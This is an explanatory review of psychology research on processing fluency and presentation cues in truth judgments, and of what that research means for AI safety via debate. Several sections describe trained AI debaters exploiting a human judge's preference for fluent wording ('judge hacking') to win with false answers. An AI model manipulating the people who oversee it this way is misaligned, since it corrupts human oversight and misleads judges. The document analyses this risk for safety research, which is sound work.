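# Processing fluency and presentation cues in human judgments of truth

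## What is processing fluency, and why does it matter for AI debate?

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy something feels to take in. "Birds of a feather flock together" is easier to take in than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly," partly because it rhymes, but both make the same claim and neither gives any reason to believe it. For several decades, psychologists have been testing whether ease alone can make a claim seem truer, for example, whether people who read the "together" version believe it more readily than people who read the "conjointly" version.

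Psychologists study whether people favor claims that read more smoothly, and the answer also matters to some AI safety researchers. These researchers propose to supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them argue for different answers in front of a person, who picks the winner. If people do favor smoother claims, an AI system might win such a debate because of its prose, even if its answer is wrong.

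### Ease, and what produces it

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, define processing fluency as the subjective experience of ease in processing a stimulus, which in this research is usually a sentence. Because fluency is the reader's experience, the same sentence can be fluent for a native speaker and difficult for someone who learned the language last year.

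Perceptual fluency is ease of seeing or hearing the words. Dark blue letters on a white screen are easier to read than pale yellow ones. Conceptual fluency is ease of grasping the meaning, for example because the idea is familiar or the context has prepared the reader for it. The psychologist Bruce Whittlesea produced conceptual fluency by changing what came before a word. "Trail" comes more easily at the end of a sentence about hikers who got lost than at the end of one about a man helping a company to build something. The letters are identical both times, so any difference in ease has to come from the meaning. Rhyme is harder to classify because it is a matter of sound, yet McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, who used the two feather sentences in an experiment in 2000, argued that it helps people understand a statement.

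Psychologists disagree about how much the source of processing ease matters. Reber and Unkelbach hold that people cannot tell one source of ease from another, so clear print and familiarity have about the same effect on judged truth. A later paper, *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, argues instead that the effect depends on whether the source of the ease matches the kind of judgment a person is making.

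A presentation cue is a feature of how a claim is worded or shown that gives no evidence for or against it, such as print color, rhyme, or sentence length. A citation or a worked calculation is not a presentation cue, because a reader could check it and learn something about the claim. Some features fall in between. For example, plainer wording can make a claim more pleasant to read, but it may also let a reader notice a gap in the reasoning.

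Some cues may make a claim seem more credible even though they make it harder to read. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) study a possible example, which they call pro-jargon bias. This is the tendency to treat technical or legalistic language as a sign of expertise even when it adds no information.

### The truth-judgment task

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants see or hear short factual statements, one at a time, and either judge each one true or false or rate its truth on a scale. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues used a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), with statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". Their study is the classic demonstration of the repetition truth effect, in which people judge a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it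 before.

Experiments on presentation cues vary one feature of how a statement is presented and keep its content the same. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Sixteen named well-known cities, and sixteen named obscure ones, as in "Osorno is in Chile". Half of the statements about obscure cities were false. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out strongly against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less.

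The color a statement is printed in has no bearing on whether its geographical claim is true. If participants judge the blue and red statements true more often, the most likely explanation is therefore that those statements were easier to read. This inference holds only if each statement appears in an easy-to-read color for some participants and in a hard-to-read color for others. Otherwise, the statements in easy-to-read colors might happen to be the more plausible ones.

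Obscure statements matter because knowledge is a better guide than color. Someone who knows that Paris is in France doesn't need to rely on a feeling of ease, so an experiment that used only statements like that one would probably find little effect, even if the cue could affect other judgments. Few participants know where Osorno is, so they are unsure whether a statement about its location is true, and a weak cue can sway them. Unkelbach used both kinds of statement in a 2007 experiment for this reason. In the training phase, he needed participants to recognize true and false statements, so they read that a day has 24 hours or that aluminum is heavier than gold. In the test phase, he wanted to see how they judged statements without knowledge, so he asked them whether cactuses can procreate by parthenogenesis.

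Experimenters make half of the statements false so that participants who guess have no reason to favor either answer. This also lets them see whether the cue raises belief in true and false statements alike. If it does, the cue has made people more credulous but no better at telling the two apart.

In this task, participants judge single sentences that no one argues for or against, and they have little at stake in the answer. An effect on trivia is therefore weak evidence for an effect on whole arguments.

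### Reading the effect sizes

Researchers report the gap between the easy and hard versions as a standardized effect size, which is the difference in means divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Three kinds of effect size appear in this literature, and confusing them can make an effect look twice as large as it is.

Suppose one group rates statements in strong print on the 1–7 scale and averages 4.5, while another group rates the same statements in weak print and averages 4.0. If the standard deviation within each group is 1.25, then d = (4.5 − 4.0) / 1.25 = 0.4.

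In small samples, d slightly overestimates the effect size. The measure g corrects for this by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. In the example, g is 0.38 with 20 people and 0.398 with 200, so the correction hardly matters in the larger sample.

The third measure, dz, applies when the same people judge both versions. The experimenter subtracts each person's average for the hard statements from that person's average for the easy ones, then divides the mean of these differences by their standard deviation. Take the same half-point gap. People who give high ratings to one set tend to give high ratings to the other, so the differences vary less from person to person than the ratings do. If their standard deviation is 0.625, then dz = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. When the two conditions have equal spread, the measures are linked by

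dz = d / √(2(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation between a person's two averages, here 0.875. The two figures agree only when r is 0.5. One half-point gap can thus appear as 0.4 in one paper and 0.8 in another.

The effect size d is easier to interpret when converted into the chance that a randomly drawn "easy" rating exceeds a randomly drawn "hard" one. If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. (The √2 is there because the difference between two independent draws has √2 times the standard deviation of a single draw.) With no effect the chance is 50%. For d = 0.4 it is 61.1%, and for d = 0.1 it is 52.8%, which is too close to 50% to notice without a large sample.

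We can also translate effect sizes into shares of "true" answers. Suppose people answer "true" whenever a statement seems true enough to pass a fixed threshold, and half of them do so for the hard version. For the easy version, an effect of d = 0.1 would raise that share to about 54%, and d = 0.4 would raise it to about 66%.

### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, note that a person training an AI system can often reward good behavior without being able to produce it, much as someone who cannot do a backflip can recognize one. But some answers are too complicated for a person even to check. For these, they propose giving the judge the help of a second AI system, equal in ability to the first, with an incentive to find flaws in its answers.

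1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing".
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and training pushes each debater to win more often.

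"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice can't rebut that, Bob wins. The judge can decide without knowing anything about passports beforehand or seeing a full list of either place's merits. After training, the developers can skip the argument and use the initial answer.

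In the original game, the debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one. Later experimenters usually assign one side the true answer and the other a false one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words and had the two write simultaneously, so that neither had the advantage of speaking last. In some experiments, a weaker AI model also stands in for the human judge.

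AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An informal game shows why one might believe it. Two people see a photograph that the judge does not. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and points to the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice marks a thin rectangle and replies that if the green were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green, but neither is. Bob now needs another lie that fits the first one and the surrounding picture, while Alice only has to keep describing what is there, until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.

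Debate also has a mathematical analogy. If the judge is a fast but limited algorithm and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A judge who only checks a single answer and its supporting evidence can settle questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, and treat the central claim as an empirical question for any particular setting.

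### Where wording comes in

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used no words. Two search programs had the full image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, received only six of its pixels. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit in advance to one false digit, the honest program won 88.9% of the time.

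The liar's remaining wins came mostly where the judge was consistently weak and the honest debater had no reply. The judge's mistakes were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest debater could never point to a dark spot where an 8 should be bright.

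A preference for fluent wording could be a similar weakness in a human judge. Bob can refute a false statement about passports, but not a rhyme, because a rhyme asserts nothing. He can only tell the judge that Alice's sentence is merely well worded and hope the judge discounts it by the right amount. Debate's central claim is about lies, so it doesn't address fluent wording, which could sway a judge without any lie.

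When both debaters write equally well, the advantage of fluency may cancel out, but only if their answers are equally easy to express. If the true answer needs several qualifications and the false one needs none, a judge who rewards ease of reading will tend to favor the false one.

Training would make matters worse, because debaters are rewarded for winning and will drift toward whatever wins. Liu and colleagues warn that if features unrelated to correctness systematically influence verdicts, training may reward models for exploiting those features instead of defending correct answers. Carro and colleagues call this kind of exploitation judge hacking, and cite a formal model in which systematic judge errors let dishonest debaters win. A larger panel of judges averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct a shared preference for sentences that are easier to read.

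Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias could reach better answers than they would alone, while a judge who gladly accepts flawed arguments would train debaters to supply them. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of judging ability lies between the two, but they did not know which side of it people fall on. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, outlines a safety argument based on debate and lists "good human input" as one of its key assumptions, meaning that people's judgments must reward correct answers reliably enough.

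Sam Bowman, who has led experiments on debate at New York University and Anthropic, raised the possibility that training the judges, an obvious remedy, will not always work. In a talk titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he asked whether people keep making the same mistake on some kinds of argument no matter how often they are corrected. He said such a blind spot could undermine the whole approach, and he did not think anyone yet had good evidence on how much to worry.

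## Why would ease of reading make a statement seem true?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why ease of reading makes a statement seem true, and these differ on which presentation cues should have any effect. Whether practice could remove a judge's preference for fluent wording also depends partly on where the preference comes from. If people have learned that easy statements tend to be true, new experience might teach them otherwise. If they are responding to something that accompanies ease, such as a half-remembered fact, teaching them to distrust ease may accomplish little.

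Much of the evidence comes from the repetition truth effect, which is hard to interpret because repetition both makes a statement easier to take in and gives people something to remember. Begg and colleagues separated the two in 1992 by telling participants that every statement from a male source was true and every statement from a female source was false, or the other way round. In a later session, participants still judged the old "false" statements true more often than new ones. A clear memory of the label would have had the opposite effect. Reber and Unkelbach take this as evidence that ease raises judged truth even when recollection doesn't.

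### Ease as a learned cue

People usually can't inspect the truth of a statement directly, so they have to judge it from cues, as they do with depth in a drawing. Two converging lines on paper look like a road running into the distance, even to someone who knows the paper is flat. *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect* (Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues, 2011) compares the feeling of ease to those lines. The feeling suggests truth, but people can decide not to act on it.

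On this view, ease suggests truth because the two have gone together in people's experience. This is to be expected because people mostly try to say true things, so listeners hear more true statements than false ones. A fact also has one true version and many false ones. The year the ice cream cone was invented, for example, should come up in conversation more often than any particular wrong year.

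Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, reasoned that if people learn the link between ease and truth from experience, an experimenter should be able to teach them the opposite. His first experiment varied ease of reading and found the usual effect. The second began with a learning phase in which participants judged obvious statements, such as "Sunlight contains ultraviolet radiation" or "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and found out after each one whether they were right. For one group, true statements appeared in a strong color and false ones in a pale color. For the other group, the colors were reversed.

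In the test phase that followed, both groups judged obscure statements, such as that Methuselah was Noah's grandfather, without feedback. The group that had seen true statements in strong colors judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, while the other group judged the harder-to-read ones true more often.

In the third experiment, participants again learned from color, but the test mixed statements they had seen before with new ones. Those who had learned that clear print goes with falsehood judged new statements true more often than repeated ones, although nobody had taught them anything about repetition. This shouldn't have happened if they had learned only about colors. Unkelbach concluded that they had learned what the feeling of ease means, whatever produces it.

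Reber and Unkelbach argue that a few minutes of training can override a lifelong habit of treating ease as a sign of truth because people learn what ease means in a particular context. An experienced reader of murder mysteries, for example, expects the obvious suspect to be innocent but doesn't conclude that obvious answers are wrong everywhere else.

People can also reinterpret ease because someone tells them to. In one of the experiments by Unkelbach and colleagues, students read 60 statements and later judged 120, half of which they had already read. With no further information, they called about 75% of the old trivia true, compared with 38% of the new (these figures are for true trivia, but false trivia gave similar results). When the experimenters said that all the earlier statements were false, the figures were 15% and 55%. But a participant could follow that instruction by answering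 "false" to whatever looked familiar, without consulting any feeling. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, tried to separate the two processes with a statistical model. They concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people have some control over how they interpret that ease.

### Pleasant feelings and "fake news"

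Ease is also mildly pleasant, and perhaps people mistake the pleasantness for truth, in which case no learning is necessary. Unkelbach and colleagues tested this with cheerful and grim versions of invented statements, for example that over 100 people a year succeed, or die, attempting to climb a certain mountain. Repetition raised judged truth for both versions, and the cheerful ones had no advantage. But *Is it all about the feeling?* (Stump, Rummel and Voss, 2021) gives the idea some support. In that study, some participants were told, falsely, that hidden images between the statements might affect their mood. Repetition raised judged truth less for these participants, as one would expect if they attributed a pleasant feeling to the images instead of the statement.

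Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, noted that the explanations predict different effects of repetition on "fake news" judgments. If ease works by being pleasant, repetition should make people less likely to call a statement fake news, or have no effect. If ease strengthens whatever answer the question invites, repetition should increase every kind of judgment, including "false". If people interpret ease according to context, repetition should increase "true" judgments in general and also "fake news" judgments of statements on social media, where people have heard that falsehoods spread widely.

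The results fit the last prediction. In the first experiment, 49 participants judged that 52% of repeated statements and 42% of new ones had been used as fake news on social media, and a larger experiment gave the same pattern. In a third experiment, participants judged whether statements were false, with no mention of social media, and repetition made them less likely to call a statement false. The fake-news question has a flaw, though. Participants had to judge whether a statement had circulated as fake news, and they might have said yes to a familiar one simply because it seemed to have circulated.

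### A reversal that did not transfer

Unkelbach's third experiment is very important to the idea that ease is a single feeling, but a later study casts doubt on that experiment. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, first tested whether people could learn directly that repetition signals falsehood. They had 45 undergraduates judge 60 obviously true or false statements and gave them feedback. For some students, the false statements were in strong colors, while for others, the false statements were ones they had read earlier and the true ones were new.

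The students then judged statements they couldn't assess from knowledge. The color training had reversed the effect of color, but after the repetition training, students still leaned toward "true" for statements they had seen before. With so few participants, the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039).

The second experiment was closer to Unkelbach's third. Students learned from color, and half of them learned that clear print goes with falsehood. But in the test phase, Silva and colleagues varied both color and repetition, so a repeated statement could be pale and a new one vivid. The students who had learned to distrust clear print applied that lesson only to color. Both groups still favored repeated statements, and this group did so more than the other. If the lesson had carried over to repetition, they should have favored new statements.

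Silva and colleagues suggest that Unkelbach's participants transferred the lesson because repetition was the only source of ease in his test. When people meet two sources of ease side by side, they can tell them apart. Their training may also have added a second link between ease and truth without erasing the older one, and people use the new link in the setting where they learned it. In that case, a debate judge who learns to discount polished prose in training exercises might stop doing so in a different setting.

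Neither experiment shows that ease caused the effect of repetition. In a memory test at the end, students recognized most of the repeated statements. They had judged true 65% of the statements they thought they remembered and 46% of the others, and the kind of training made no clear difference. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that people may have judged the repeated statements true simply because they remembered them.

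These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a single sentence of instruction reversed the effect of repetition. The likely reason is that "everything you saw earlier is false" gives people a rule they can apply when they recognize a statement, while the students in Silva's first experiment had to work out the rule for themselves. Begg's participants knew which source was lying, but to use this they had to remember which source each statement came from. A warning may therefore work best when the judge can easily tell which statements it covers, which is not the case for "discount anything that is better written than it deserves."

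### Links in memory

The feeling of ease may be a by-product of whatever makes a statement seem true, rather than the cause. In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) propose that people judge a statement by what its parts refer to in memory and by whether those references fit together. Someone who reads "Osorno is in Chile" for the first time may have nothing in memory that connects Osorno with Chile. Reading it creates a connection, which agrees with the statement on the second reading and so makes it seem true.

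This account makes predictions that an explanation based only on a feeling of ease would not. A new statement should gain credibility if it shares references with statements the person has already read, and the fourth of Unkelbach and Rom's five experiments found that it does. The first three showed that both the number of references and their coherence affect judged truth. Coherence matters because a contradiction can be easy to read. After someone reads "Osorno is in Chile", most of "Osorno is in Peru" is familiar, but the remembered link between Osorno and Chile counts against it.

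If only links in memory affected judged truth, printing a sentence in dark blue would have no effect, because color adds no links. Rhyme would have no effect either unless it helped people connect the ideas. Mixed results for such cues would therefore support the theory. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the evidence in about those terms, with a very robust effect of repetition and mixed results for visual contrast.

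Explanations based on links between references and on ease of processing can be compatible. A statement with many coherent references is also easier to process, so, as Stump and colleagues point out, the reference-based theory can explain where ease comes from. *Truth by Repetition* (Unkelbach, Koch and colleagues, 2019) likewise uses coherent references to relate older explanations, such as recognition and familiarity, to one another. Researchers still dispute whether ease matters when the links stay the same.

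### Ease that comes as a surprise

People may also ignore ease that they expect. The idea comes from a 1998 memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams, which Reber and Unkelbach describe. Participants studied real words, pronounceable non-words such as HENSION, and awkward ones such as STOFWUS, then tried to pick out the studied items from a mix of old and new ones. They most often mistook new items like HENSION for ones they had studied. If ease alone created a sense of familiarity, they would have made this mistake most often with real words, which were the easiest to process. People expect to read real words easily, but when a non-word is surprisingly easy to read, a natural explanation is that they have seen it before.

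On this account, people judging truth compare how easily they process a statement with how easily they expected to, and respond only to the difference. A clearly printed sentence should therefore seem truer after several faint ones, but not among other clear ones. Hansen and colleagues found roughly this with color contrast in 2008. The results for repetition are similar. Stump and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Dechêne and colleagues in which repeated statements seemed truer only when mixed with new ones.

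Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, makes the weaker claim that people are more sensitive to changes in ease than to steady ease. This is why experiments in which each participant sees both easy and hard statements tend to find larger effects than those in which one group sees only easy statements and another only hard ones. An AI debate resembles the first kind of experiment because the judge reads the two debaters in alternation, so a debater would benefit from the contrast with an opponent who writes badly.

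Schwarz agrees with Reber and Unkelbach that people notice how easy something feels but not why. For example, readers who see exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font expect the exercise to be harder. Once people trace the feeling to an irrelevant source, it should lose its influence, so a debater might make an opponent's claim less persuasive by pointing out that it is well worded.

### The right kind of ease for the question

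*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* argues that the source of ease should match the judgment. Truth concerns what a statement means, so conceptual fluency should influence judgments of truth more than perceptual fluency does, and the reverse should hold for judgments of appearance. This argument is more plausible if people can tell sources of ease apart, as the students in Silva's experiment seemed to. It also has some precedent in a 1993 study by Whittlesea, in which a helpful sentence influenced people's judgments of whether words were related in meaning, but the visual clarity of the words did not, except when he told participants that clarity was relevant.

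Silva's experiments could not settle the question, because repetition may have been a stronger manipulation than color, in which case it would have the larger effect on any judgment. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* therefore includes two judgments. In its first experiment, 264 online participants saw 56 trivia statements, some repeating earlier content and some new, in strong or weak contrast. Some participants rated truth and others rated how attractive the statement looked. The repeated statements were paraphrases, so participants met the same meaning in different words. For instance, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys."

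Across the two experiments in the paper, repeating content affected judgments of truth more than contrast did, while the reverse was true for attractiveness. If one manipulation had simply been stronger, it would have had the larger effect on both judgments, so this is good evidence that the kind of ease matters, at least for trivia. How a statement is printed may still affect whether people judge it true, and the paper allows that people may use whatever ease is available when they have nothing better to go on.

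If some kinds of ease affect judgments of truth more than others, that would be both reassuring and worrying for debate. Fonts and colors, which are easy to standardize, would matter least. Familiar ideas and plain meaning would have the most effect, and no formatting rule can remove the ease they create.

### When ease is good evidence

Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on ease to judge truth can be justified. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if the process behind it yields true answers often enough. They take "often enough" to mean more often than chance, and say that ease meets this standard provided that most of the statements a person has encountered are true.

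A small example shows why. Suppose a fact has two versions in circulation, one true and one false. Maria once heard someone mention one of them, a person who gets such things right 80% of the time, but she no longer remembers what they said. Now a stranger puts one of the two versions to her, and before considering how it feels she gives it a 50% chance of being true. It will feel easy if it is the version she heard before. A true version therefore feels easy with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule,

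P(true | easy) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Ease is as reliable here as the person Maria heard the statement from. If that person is right half the time, the probability that the statement is true is 0.5, and ease doesn't help her judge it. If the person is right 20% of the time, the probability is 0.2, and Maria should treat ease as a sign of falsehood, as did the group that saw clear print paired with false statements in its learning phase.

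But a sentence can also feel easy because of its wording. Suppose good wording makes the version Maria hasn't heard feel easy half of the time. A true version now feels easy with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and a false one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If a version feels easy, Maria should now be only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% confident that it's true.

Finally, suppose the stranger is a debater who wants to win and makes every sentence read smoothly, whether or not it is true. The probability of smooth prose is now 1 for both true and false answers, so Maria should stay at 50%. If true answers need qualifications that spoil the prose a tenth of the time, while false ones always read smoothly, the probabilities are 0.9 and 1, and she should drop to 47%. If she keeps trusting ease as much as before out of habit, she will be 80% sure of claims that are false about half of the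 time.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024) presents a formal model in which a listener should adjust her response to repetition according to how reliable the speaker is. The model's inputs include the speaker's credibility, how many true and false statements the speaker could have made, and how plausible the statement was to begin with. Believing repeated statements more improves accuracy when the speaker usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. The model reproduces some known findings, such as that each further repetition adds less to belief. It also makes a new prediction that the effect of repetition should shrink or reverse when the speaker is usually wrong.

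To test this, Orchinik and colleagues showed participants 16 news headlines over three rounds. In one condition 12 of the headlines were true, and in the other only 4 were. Participants then rated their belief in 18 headlines, including the 6 repeated ones, on a 100-point scale. The preprint of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, with 4,947 participants, reports that repetition had a substantially smaller effect in the mostly false condition. Most people in that condition showed no effect, and some lowered their belief in repeated headlines.

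People seem to make a similar adjustment for speakers they already distrust. In an experiment reported in *Repetition Does Not Increase Belief in Claims From Distrusted Politicians*, 2,484 American partisans read real claims by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Repeating a claim didn't increase belief among participants who distrusted the politician making it. People also have reason to distrust advertising, but Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the repetition truth effect in contexts of both low and high exposure to advertising, though not when people were focusing on accuracy.

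A judge in an AI debate is in a harder position than a voter who distrusts one politician, because the judge knows that one debater may be defending a wrong answer but not which one. General suspicion therefore doesn't help the judge choose between them. These experiments also don't show whether people would learn to discount good writing. Orchinik and colleagues varied how many headlines were true but not how well they were written, so participants couldn't learn that a source can make false claims as easy to read as true ones.

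## Does the look of the page make a statement seem truer?

Changing the print is the simplest way to vary how easily people process a sentence, because an experimenter can make it harder to read without changing its wording. Psychologists have drawn broad conclusions from such experiments. Song and Schwarz (2010), for instance, wrote that what is easy to read also seems easy to do, pretty, good and true. The evidence about truth was never as strong as this implies, and a recent failure to reproduce a key result has weakened it further.

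### Color contrast

Much of this literature goes back to Reber and Schwarz's experiment with colored statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Participants judged the moderately visible statements true about half the time, as expected from guessing, and the highly visible ones true significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* that the effect doesn't depend on having met a statement before, and that anything that makes a statement feel easier to process will probably make it seem truer. They suspected that clear print makes a statement feel familiar, which people take as a sign that they have heard it before and that it is probably right.

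The effect Silva and colleagues report is small (d = 0.13). If people call half of the hard-to-read statements true, an effect of this size means they would call about 55% of the easy-to-read ones true. For comparison, Silva and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues that put the effect of repetition on judged truth at d = 0.49.

Parks and Toth (2006), in *Fluency, Familiarity, Aging, and the Illusion of Truth*, varied the graphic style of statements to make some easy to read and others difficult. Silva and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.12 from this work, but it was an interaction, meaning the effect of print depended on another variable in the experiment. Print had no significant effect overall. Parks and Toth did find that people judged claims truer the more familiar they seemed, as expected under Reber and Schwarz's explanation. But a claim can also seem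 familiar because it is plausible or because the person half knows it, so this correlation is weak evidence about the effect of print.

Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported a much larger effect in 2008, which Silva and colleagues put at d = 0.51. They showed participants a series of statements at one level of contrast, then a statement whose contrast either matched the series or differed from it. People rated high-contrast statements truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast changed. This fits the theory that people respond to ease of processing only when they don't expect it.

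The largest effect sizes, from d = 1.09 to d = 1.65, come from Unkelbach's second experiment, in which participants first learned to link clear print with truth or with falsehood. They show how strongly people can respond to color after such training, but they are a poor guide to how people respond without it.

Changing a statement's color can do more than change its legibility, because colors can also have meanings. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) cites work by Nadarevic and colleagues in which people associated green with "true" and red with "false", though only when both colors appeared in the same context. This association probably didn't create Reber and Schwarz's result. They used red for easy-to-read statements and green for harder ones, so the association would have worked against it.

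### Faster to read but no truer

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce the 2008 result in two online studies, one of them preregistered. Participants saw statements in blocks of high or low contrast, and the blocks varied in length. If surprise causes the effect, it should be larger after a long run of pale statements than after a short one, because the sudden change to clear print should be more surprising.

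In one condition, Aktepe and Heck added a phase in which participants calibrated their colors. Silva and colleagues had pointed out that experimenters usually report the colors they meant to show rather than the colors that appeared on the screen. The problem is worse online, where participants use different screens.

In two experiments by Aktepe and Heck, neither the level of color contrast nor a sudden change in it affected how true participants judged statements to be. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the clearer print made them easier to process. Aktepe and Heck combined these experiments with the published ones in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect of color contrast on truth judgments may be less robust than researchers had thought.

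The new result is harder to reconcile with the large effect reported in 2008 than with the small one reported in 1999, because a small effect is easier to miss. Suppose that the true effect is d = 0.13, that each participant judges both versions, and that people's averages for the two versions correlate at 0.5. An experimenter then needs about 465 participants for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 229, the number Reber and Schwarz tested, the chance is about even, so a study of that size could easily miss the effect, and detecting it would take some luck. On the same assumptions, an effect of d = 0.51 would take only about 30 participants to detect.

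Defenders of the theory could argue that the statements in the new studies may not have differed enough in how easy they felt to read, even if they differed in how fast people read them. Researchers often use speed as an objective measure of fluency, but the theory is about a feeling, and someone could read a sentence a fraction of a second faster without feeling that it was easier. This defense makes the theory hard to test. If faster reading doesn't count as evidence of greater fluency, defenders can always explain a failure to find an effect by saying that participants didn't feel the difference.

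Experimenters in this field are also unlikely to have generally used colors that were too similar. Web designers measure contrast on a scale from 1:1, for text in the same color as its background, to 21:1, for black on white, and the usual accessibility standard sets a minimum of 4.5:1 for ordinary text. Unkelbach, and later Silva and colleagues, used two blues with contrasts of about 4.2:1 and 1.3:1 against a white screen, and two reds with contrasts of about 2.7:1 and 1.3:1. The pale versions are barely legible, and even the "easy" versions fall short of the standard. Two debaters' arguments in slightly different fonts would differ far less in legibility.

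Perhaps the manipulation is too obvious. Someone squinting at pale blue letters knows why the sentence is hard to read and may discount the difficulty, as Schwarz's account predicts. If that explains the null result, cues that people don't notice, such as plainer wording, could still have an effect. But it doesn't explain the earlier studies, in which the colors were just as visible and people apparently failed to discount the difficulty.

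People may also have little reason to treat clear print as a sign of truth. In *When Fluency Signals Truth*, Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) had 88 students judge 56 obscure statements, all of them true, in color combinations that were easy or hard to read. After each answer, the students received made-up feedback, which always implied to one group that easy-to-read statements were true and hard-to-read ones false, and to the other that readability had nothing to do with truth. Across five experiments, people relied more on readability when it had previously led them to answers marked correct. Outside the laboratory, true and false claims appear in equally clear print, so most people will not have learned to associate clear print with either.

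The theory is therefore at least partly at fault, in particular the strong version, in which ease is a single feeling that raises judged truth whatever produces it. If that version were right, faster reading would have raised judged truth in the new studies, and it didn't. The studies don't rule out weaker versions, such as the one in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, where the source of the ease matters. But if a weaker version is right, a result about print doesn't support any conclusion about rhyme or simple sentences, and each cue needs its own evidence.

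### Hard print and careful reasoning

Some psychologists have argued that hard-to-read print can improve judgment. The idea has been tested with questions such as "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball?" Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In 2007 Alter and colleagues reported that people did better on such questions when the font was hard to read. They suggested that the difficulty acts as a warning, which leads people to reconsider the answer that first comes to mind.

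*The Moses illusion* likewise proposes that how easily people process information affects how carefully they process it. The illusion is that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. If print that is easy to read encourages people to skim, print that is harder to read should help them notice the wrong name.

The idea that hard-to-read print makes people think harder differs from the claim that clear print makes statements seem truer, although both predict that people will accept more statements from a clear page. If difficulty only made statements seem less true, people would reject more true statements as well as more false ones, and they would be no more accurate. If difficulty made them think harder, they would get better at telling true statements from false ones. The distinction matters for AI debate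 because, in the second case, printing the arguments in a form that is harder to read would be an easy way to improve a judge's accuracy.

In 2015 Meyer and colleagues pooled the original experiment with later attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read fonts did not help people solve the problems. Antes and colleagues mention another doubt, from studies of memory. When people remember hard-to-read material better, it may be because odd-looking text stands out and attracts attention. If so, the benefit would disappear when everything on the page looked equally odd, as in a debate transcript printed entirely in a hard-to-read font.

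### Photos that prove nothing

A related photo can make a claim more believable even when the photo gives no evidence for it. Newman and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches" when it appeared beside a picture of a bowl of macadamia nuts. Researchers call this the truthiness effect.

In experiments published in 2012, Newman and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities, half of them with a photo of the celebrity at work, and asked whether each person was alive. People were more likely to say yes when they saw a photo. But when the researchers asked another group whether each person was dead, the photos made them more likely to say yes to that too. The photos can't have been evidence for both claims. One explanation is that a photo makes it easier to picture the person and to think of reasons for whichever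 claim is being judged.

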